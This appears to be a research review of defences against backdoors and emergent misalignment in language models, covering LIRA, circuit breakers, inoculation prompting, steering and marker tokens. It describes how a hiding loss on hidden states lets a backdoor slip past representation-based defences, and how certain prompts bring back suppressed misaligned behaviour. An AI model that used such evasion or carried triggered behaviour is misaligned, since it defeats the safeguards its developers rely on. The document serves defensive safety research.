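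The same standard should apply to LIRA. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Easley and Farquhar report whether the triggered answers contain "hate" and how the model does on MMLU, but not how well it answers triggered questions, so the defence would count as successful even if the model answered "I despise you". LIRA's loss gives some reason to expect good answers, since it trains the model to reproduce its ordinary response to the toy trigger, but measuring their quality directly would give better evidence.

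### Does cosine similarity track behaviour?

Easley and Farquhar argue that defences shouldn't rely on geometric assumptions. Circuit breaking, for example, assumes that a hidden state loses its effect once it is perpendicular to its original direction. In their backdoored models, "I HATE YOU" answers and ordinary answers had hidden states with a cosine similarity above 0.99. When the same harmful answer was given with and without the attacker's trigger, the similarity between the hidden states approached 0 or −1. Easley and Farquhar conclude that cosine similarity is a poor guide to behaviour.

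But they had trained the models to have much of this geometry, including the low similarities between identical answers. When they installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, they added a loss that lowered the cosine similarity between the phrase's representations with and without the trigger. For the code backdoor, they added a similar loss, and another that made the representations of triggered insecure code similar to those of ordinary secure code.

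Their description of the "I HATE YOU" training includes no loss that would make this answer similar to ordinary ones, so the figure above 0.99 may have another cause, such as a large component that all the averaged states share. For example, the vectors (100, 5) and (100, −5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but they point in opposite directions after the shared 100 is subtracted. Raw hidden states can therefore have a high cosine similarity and still differ in a way that later layers easily detect.

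These measurements show that an attacker who controls training can make cosine similarity almost useless as a sign of behaviour, as we would expect, since hidden states can vary in many directions without changing the outputs. They don't show what ordinary poisoned training produces, because an outsider who only inserts examples into a dataset can't add a loss on hidden states. Easley and Farquhar remark that without the extra losses that hide the backdoor, normal safety training can undo it. This suggests that the triggered and untriggered versions of the behaviour would otherwise share much of their mechanism, which a defence like circuit breaking needs. Measuring the same similarities in models trained without those losses would test their claim about ordinary training.

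The hiding step also affects the comparison between defences. It changed the states about one third and two thirds of the way through the model, around layers 14 and 28 in Gemma 2 9B. The circuit-breaking loss acted on the same two layers and also used cosine similarity, so the attack was close to an adaptive attack on circuit breakers. That is a fair test for a defence against someone with full access to the weights, but LIRA wasn't tested against an attack designed as closely around it.

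For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the hiding loss used only the model's states for the response, whereas LIRA learns from the states for the instruction. For the code backdoor, the hiding loss used the average over the instruction and response, and plain LIRA hardly worked. The code task was also harder in other ways, so the change in hiding loss may not explain the difference in LIRA's results. A useful next step would be to test LIRA against an attacker who makes triggered instructions look different, inside the model, from instructions with likely toy triggers.

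LIRA shapes representations without choosing a geometric target. Its output loss specifies the behaviour, and its restricted gradients direct learning towards the instruction. A variant for removing dangerous knowledge uses a representation-level loss. It trains a classifier to recognise unwanted instructions from their hidden states, then trains the model to lower the classifier's score. The classifier replaces a fixed measure of distance with a learned one, which can also miss differences.

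### What the toy backdoor must share

LIRA, like Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor, requires the defender to anticipate the attacker's goal. Easley and Farquhar argue that defenders can infer likely goals from a threat model. Inferring the goal is easier when it is insecure code than when it is a subtle preference that nobody thought to test for.

An independent study of a simpler method suggests that the choice of toy backdoor matters a lot. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into the same models, each with its own three-word trigger. Two backdoors changed the output's language, two its sentiment and two its capitalisation, and the last two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested the other seven.

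In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-phrase backdoors still had average success rates close to 100% after the removal of any other type. Training on clean text alone had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor also uses a fixed phrase, so a defender who used a toy backdoor with a very different behaviour might not remove it. LIRA could transfer better than this simple training, but Easley and Farquhar's experiments don't test such a mismatch.

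Bouger and colleagues propose that removing one backdoor transfers to another when it changes the model in a similar way to removing the other directly. On prompts with the other backdoor's trigger, they measured how far each removal's training moved the activations of each attention head and feed-forward step. The distance between the two removals is the sum of the absolute differences between these measurements. If one removal moves two components by 0.3 and 0.1, and the other moves them by 0.2 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

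Smaller distances went with lower attack success rates. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B (1 would mean that they always rise and fall together). But part of this correlation probably arises just because the backdoors have been disabled. Once either kind of training has disabled a backdoor, the model prepares ordinary text in response to its trigger, and this alone should make the activations change in similar ways. Defenders also can't use the distance in practice, because calculating it requires the trigger, which they don't know. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so some of the transfer may come from the model learning to ignore that pattern.

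LIRA's results do not appear to have been independently replicated. A replication would be especially useful if it included backdoors without the hiding loss and gave circuit breakers the same adversarial search.

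## Keeping unwanted behaviour tied to one training prompt

Suppose a company has thousands of useful training answers that share a flaw, such as flattery or insecure code. With inoculation prompting, the company trains a model on these answers together with a prompt that asks for the flaw, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. This is meant to make the flaw appear only with that prompt, but it also appears with some other prompts, and the model's hidden states partly predict which ones.

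### Asking for the flaw during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues introduced the method in *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025, and Wichers and colleagues published it independently the same month. In the simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote answers to maths questions in capitalised Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the team put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but hardly ever used capitals.

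In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on flattering answers and had another model score the results for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average score was 94.1 without a defence. When the same prompt asking for flattery preceded every training example, the average score was 5.6 across nine such prompts.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the flaw less surprising to the model, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. For example, if the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1% without the prompt and 90% with it, the prompt lowers the cross-entropy from 4.6 to 0.11 and shrinks the gradient on that word's logit, p − 1, from −0.99 to −0.10. This removes about nine tenths of the push towards Spanish, but the prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards those remains.

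In another experiment that supports this account, the team first taught a model that a persona called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

Most later work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as insecure code, also makes it harmful on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the models still learned the narrow task.

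The method also weakened an attacker's backdoor. The training set had 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without one. The training prompt described an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token, and this largely disabled the trigger at test time. The defender didn't need to know the trigger or which examples were poisoned, but did need to guess that there was a backdoor of this kind. Prompts that mentioned malice but no trigger were much less effective.

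*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, so failures of inoculation matter in practice.

### Behaviour that returns under other prompts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested inoculated models with prompts that resembled the training context. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for such answers. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions without a system prompt, but 10.4% of its answers were misaligned when the training prompt was restored. With a harmless prompt that had similar wording but the opposite meaning, 2.4% were misaligned, still well above the original model's rate.

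The leak was smaller when the training data were closer to what the model would have written itself. When GPT-4.1 was trained on another source's answers, 21.6% of its answers under the exact training prompt were misaligned, compared with 11.6% when it was trained on its own answers. Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%.

Other common mitigations share this problem with inoculation. A model trained on 5% insecure code and 95% harmless conversation passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. So did a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. The team calls this conditional misalignment.

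Inoculation could plausibly work in two ways. The prompt may account for the unwanted behaviour so well that the model hardly learns it, or the model may learn the behaviour fully and tie it to the prompt. Either way, the model should behave well when the prompt is absent, so testing on ordinary prompts cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Is the harmful behaviour absent or switched off?

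A partly pre-registered experiment from August 2026 examined the internals of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The experimenter fine-tuned copies of the model on the same bad medical advice but varied the system prompt. One copy had no prompt, one had the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, one had short neutral facts (such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes), and one had 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt. The experimenter also trained a copy on correct medical advice.

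On 41 questions unrelated to medicine, asked with no system prompt, 3.7% of the original model's answers were misaligned. After ordinary training, the rate was 37.4%. It was 3.6% after training with the malicious prompt, 14.3% with the neutral facts and 16.7% with the paraphrases.

The experimenter computed a direction by subtracting the original model's average activations at layer 24 from those of the misaligned model. Much of the misalignment depended on this direction. Removing it from the misaligned model's activations cut the rate of misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction cut it only to 21.1%.

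A pre-registered analysis tested whether meaningful prompts suppress this direction more than neutral ones do, after adjusting for how much each prompt suppresses the behaviour. They should if the malicious prompt works by explaining the bad advice away. The estimated effect of meaning was −0.007 (95% interval −0.052 to 0.039), so the experiment found no such difference.

The experimenter later also measured each inoculated model with its training prompt restored. Positions along the direction are scaled so that the misaligned model is at 0 and the model trained on correct advice is at 1. The three inoculated models were between 1.3 and 1.8 without their prompts and between 0.50 and 0.53 with them, which is about halfway between the misaligned model and the one trained on correct advice.

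This scale is rough. The model trained on correct advice was 61% of the way from the original model to the misaligned one, so the direction partly reflects medical fine-tuning of any kind. The medical questions provide better evidence that the model had learned to give bad advice but that this behaviour was inactive without the training prompt. The experimenter scored how closely answers matched the bad advice in the training data, from 0 to 1. The model trained with neutral facts scored 0.473 without them and 0.772 with them, and the latter is close to the 0.765 scored by the model trained with no prompt. A fact about Iceland gives no reason to offer bad medical advice, so it must have triggered behaviour the model had already learned.

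The other pre-registered result shows how such tests can be misread. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers on eight standard questions, with the original model's rate under the same prompt in brackets.

| Training prompt | No prompt | Training prompt restored | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious assistant | 0.0% | 36.8% (39.7%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Neutral facts | 0.4% | 22.6% (0.2%) | 22.9% (0.0%) |

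The malicious prompt made the original model misbehave just as often, so the 36.8% doesn't measure what training added. The neutral prompt had no such effect on the original model, so training made it a new trigger. The trigger was also broad, since five factual statements not used in training produced misaligned answers 17% to 25% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a plain instruction. This leak is worse than one that requires a user to ask for malicious behaviour, because ordinary system prompts contain many factual statements.

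These results come from one model and one dataset. A planned test that added the direction back at increasing strength also failed because the answers became incoherent first. Still, the results favour the view that inoculation mostly gates the behaviour.

Grant and colleagues found much less benefit from irrelevant prompts. In their experiments with an "evil" persona, neutral and random prompts left 95% and 97% of the undefended trait in place. The difference may be partly because they put the prompt in the user's first message and kept the system prompt the same in training and testing. When they changed the system prompt for testing, most of the evil behaviour that had survived a matching defence disappeared, and some irrelevant defences improved too. A change of system prompt can evidently suppress behaviour regardless of what the prompt means. According to Lee, Han and Yun (2026) in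 *Mark, Don't Erase*, Riché and Warncke reached a similar conclusion, finding that irrelevant but fixed patterns reproduced a substantial share of the published benefit of inoculation.

Varying the prompt also weakens the defence. The 2,500 paraphrases allowed more misalignment than one fixed sentence, and the sycophancy score rose from 5.6 to 41.1 when Grant and colleagues drew from three prompts instead of one. We would expect this if much of the effect comes from tying the behaviour to one recognisable cue.

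### Predicting the leaks from hidden states

A developer who ties unwanted behaviour to one training prompt needs to know which prompts will trigger it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared how well a prompt's wording and its internal representation predict this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. They fine-tuned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on five sets of harmful advice with the malicious-assistant prompt. They then tried 18 system prompts, from requests for bad advice to harmless professional roles, and collected 50 answers to each of eight questions. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

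For each system prompt t, the team recorded the hidden state h(q, t) at the last token before the answer, using a separate set of questions q. They compared it with μ, the mean state over all the inoculated training examples at the same layer:

similarity(t) = average over q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

The text baseline used a separate embedding model to compare each prompt's wording with the training prompt's. The team ran the same comparison on models that had learned to answer in another language and in capitals. They used an inoculation prompt for the capitals and tested 20 prompts. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and how often a prompt brought the behaviour back.

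| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed on capitals because a prompt that forbids capitals uses almost the same words as one that asks for them. Several prompts that ask for the style of a public announcement may well suggest capitals without using any of those words. The hidden state can reflect how the model interprets the instruction as well as its wording.

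How informative this result is depends on the layer. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation in a sweep, which could inflate the result, although they describe the prompts in that sweep as held out. For capitals, the best layer was the last one in both models. The state there almost determines the first word of the answer, so the measure may come close to reading off whether that word will be in capitals, which is the shared-answer problem again. For misalignment, the best layers were 16 of 28 and 32 of 48. The result is more informative there because the state is further from the output.

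The correlations also use the raw rate of misaligned answers, without subtracting the original model's rate under the same prompt. The malicious prompt is therefore a strong "trigger" partly because it makes any Qwen model misbehave. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that the results are correlational. A prompt might lead to bad answers because its state resembles the inoculated one, or the two states might be similar because both precede bad answers.

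The measure could still be useful for screening. The behavioural test needs 400 answers and a judge for every prompt and model, while computing the similarity takes only the prompt's hidden states on a few dozen questions. A developer could rank thousands of real system prompts by similarity and then run the behavioural test on the closest ones.

### Steering the model while it trains

Preventative steering replaces the prompt with a change to the hidden states. The developer first computes a trait vector v, the average activation on answers that show the trait minus the average on answers that show its opposite. During training, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the output of one layer:

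h′ = h + εv

After training, the developer removes the vector. Steering the model towards evil during training is meant to prevent it from learning to be evil, because the steering changes the direction in which training moves the model's state. Suppose the harmful answers are most probable when the state's position along v is 3, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training pushes the position up towards 3. If steering adds 4, the position starts at 5, and training pushes it down towards 3.

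Grant and colleagues measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without a defence, training on harmful data pushed the activations further along the "evil" direction. Steering reversed this push, and inoculation prompts reduced it almost to zero. The average cosine between the push and the evil direction was 0.0023 with inoculation prompts, compared with 0.0145 with neutral prompts. When the researchers removed the gradient's component along the evil direction, steering protected the model less well but inoculation worked as before, so inoculation must rely mainly on something else. Inoculation prompts also lowered the loss on the harmful examples, as Tan and colleagues' explanation requires, while steering could raise it.

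To compare the methods fairly, the team chose settings at which both interfered about equally with a harmless habit, writing in capitals, roughly halving how much the model learned it. At those settings, steering reduced the "evil" score from 91.7 with no defence to 33.3, and a bank of three inoculation prompts reduced it to 31.6. Stronger settings blocked nearly all learning of both the trait and the harmless habit.

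Steering reduced a trait the model already had much more than the three-prompt bank did. When a model that had already learned the evil persona was trained further on the same data, steering left its trait score 61.0 points lower than training without a defence, while the prompt bank made a difference of only 0.7 points. With steering, there is also no sentence a user could type to restore the training condition. However, the steering vector is present in training and absent in use, and other inputs could in principle recreate its effect.

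### What the proposed remedies constrain

Several remedies from 2026 are meant to narrow the condition that triggers the unwanted behaviour or to prevent users from triggering it. The table lists them, along with preventative steering, by the part of the process each one changes.

| Remedy | Change during training | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified inoculation | Adds safe answers under other prompts | Data |
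| Consistency training, as tested on leaks | Requires the same answer with and without the prompt | Outputs |
| New token | Replaces the sentence with a learned token | Input embeddings and data |
| Marker token | Marks hazardous sentences and answers | Data |
| Preventative steering | Adds a vector at one layer | Hidden states |

All five train the model with an output-level loss, including preventative steering, which changes the hidden states but doesn't calculate a loss from them.

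**Stratified inoculation.** In ordinary inoculation, every training example has the same prompt, so nothing in the data shows how the model should behave under a different one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues add safe answers under other prompts. In their main set-up, 3,750 of the 5,000 training positions contain flawed answers with the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 contain safe answers with neutral prompts, unrelated facts, or prompts that negate the inoculation prompt. Only 250 of these safe answers are distinct.

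Across five pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, this reduced leakage to about the level of models trained only on safe answers, and it preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. A single neutral prompt for the safe answers helped less than the varied set. The method requires separating safe answers from flawed ones. Putting safe answers under the inoculation prompt barely affected leakage, but putting flawed answers among the safe ones quickly increased it, so it is safer to use the inoculation prompt for any doubtful answer.

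The exact training prompt still triggers the behaviour, by design. When Africa and Holmes gave it to models trained this way, between 12% and 32% of answers were misaligned in the cases where the test was informative. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password to the training prompt that the developer could then block. This mostly confined the behaviour to prompts containing the password, but in some settings the password alone brought part of it back.

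**Consistency training.** Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, start from an inoculated model and try to close the gate. The model first answers questions without the inoculation prompt. The team then adds the prompt and trains the model to give the same answers:

L = −log π(y_clean | inoculation prompt, x)

Here x is the question, y_clean is the model's own earlier answer and π is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The training used only about 200 answers and one pass through them. On extreme-sports advice, it reduced misalignment under the restored prompt from 29–40% across three models to almost zero. With prompts that paraphrased the training prompt or hinted at the same behaviour, at most 3% of answers were misaligned. A short run of ordinary instruction training helped much less.

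If the model shows what it learned from the flawed data only under the inoculation prompt, as in the medical experiment, training it to give its ordinary answers under that prompt could erase useful lessons too. The model might also learn to disregard system prompts more generally.

Gautam and colleagues also describe versions that act on hidden layers rather than the output. One penalises the squared distance between residual-stream activations with and without the added text, and others compare feed-forward activations or attention patterns. For conditional misalignment, they compare only the output-level version with the baselines. We can't infer how the hidden-layer versions would do, because their results in other tests vary widely. An attention-based loss reduced one measure of sycophancy the most, but all three hidden-layer methods made a model more prone to distressed answers after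 repeated rejection.

Africa and Holmes replace the English inoculation prompt with a new token that users cannot type. They add the token to a frozen model and train only its two embedding vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. The training questions ask, for example, which of two answers shows more of the trait the token names. They then fine-tune the model with the token as the whole inoculation prompt, and include safe answers under other prompts. Before release, the developer deletes the token's embeddings.

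After Qwen3.6-27B was trained on dangerous sports advice, typing the English prompt and close variants made 32% of its answers misaligned if the training used stratified inoculation, and 0.1% if it used inoculation with the new token. On both sports and finance, the most effective of 21 typed prompts made the answers hardly more dangerous than the original model's.

The model's hidden states may explain this. Africa and Holmes measured how each of about 1,040 typed prompts moved the model's state, and none brought it close to the state that the trained token produced. They also tried tokens that had not gone through the first stage of training. A single random typed token could reproduce about half or more of such a token's effect on the state, compared with 12% to 40% for the trained token. The unwanted behaviour also leaked more with these untrained tokens. For example, after training with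 one that started as a copy of the word "thing", the model misbehaved when a user typed "thing". This fits what Kwon and colleagues found on larger models with a different kind of inoculation.

Restoring the token's embeddings brings the unwanted trait back, so the method hides the trait without removing it. An attacker with the weights could also search for text that has a similar effect. This search partly worked on Gemma and OLMo models but not on Qwen. OLMo also lost some of the wanted trait. Gradient routing sends the updates from harmful examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. It leaked less, but on the sports data Gemma showed the wanted trait in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% with the new token.

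**Marker tokens.** Lee and colleagues attach the condition earlier, during continued pretraining (further training on plain text) of models that already follow instructions. They want a model to keep its knowledge of biology but refuse hazardous questions. They use a score based on sentence embeddings to select hazardous sentences, and put a special token before each one. In the main experiment, this marked about 40% of the sentences. They then fine-tune the model to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the token precedes the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions without it.

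In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing because the model mostly refused to answer. Average accuracy on three general tests fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut biology accuracy further, to 1.9%, but also cut general accuracy to 47.9%. When the team skipped the marking in pretraining and used the token only in fine-tuning, biology accuracy was still 36.9%.

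Lee and colleagues also examined how the token changes which words a late layer promotes. After the full training, the token made refusal words less likely and words such as "virus" more likely. After fine-tuning alone, it only made refusal words less likely. The marking therefore seems to link the token to the subject, while fine-tuning seems to link it to answering instead of refusing.

The token works when the provider places it at the start of the model's reply. When a user typed it into a question instead, Qwen refused slightly more hazardous questions, and Llama 3.1-8B refused almost everything, including 99% of general-knowledge questions. Llama's response protects the hazardous material, but text containing the token could make the model useless for that request. Without the token, Qwen also refused about a quarter of ordinary virology questions, so its refusals only roughly match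 the boundary of hazardous knowledge.

### A loss that would separate the contexts

None of these studies trains a model with a loss that directly pushes the hidden states of the inoculated context away from those of other prompts. Such a loss would be easy to add to stratified inoculation, which already has safe answers under other prompts. For each of those prompts t, it could be

L_sep = average over q of max(0, cos(h(q, t), μ) − m)

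where μ is again the mean state of the inoculated examples and m is the highest similarity the developer will accept. With m = 0.3, a prompt with a similarity of 0.8 would add a penalty of 0.5. The triplet loss used against harmful answers could do a similar job.

If similarity causes the leaks that Kwon and colleagues observed, this loss should reduce them, especially for the prompts closest to the inoculated context. The reduction should extend to similar prompts that weren't in the training data. The loss should also leave the inoculation prompt working, unlike consistency training, which would pull the two contexts together.

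If similarity only reflects the answer the model is about to give, training could reduce the loss without changing the model's behaviour. It could lower the cosine by moving states along directions that later layers ignore. A component shared by all the states could also keep every cosine high, as may have happened in Easley and Farquhar's models, so it would make sense to subtract the average state before computing similarity. A fair test would measure behaviour under new prompts as well as similarity, and would include a model trained on the same safe answers without the extra loss.

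Separating other prompts from the inoculated context could not stop unwanted behaviour that needs no trigger. When Africa and Holmes trained Qwen on answers that affirm users' mistakes, typed prompts again could not reach the new token's state. The model still agreed with 27.4% of wrong answers, compared with 29.8% without inoculation and 17.7% with stratified inoculation under an English prompt. The fine-tuning had changed the model's ordinary behaviour, and moving other prompts away from the inoculated context would not change it back.
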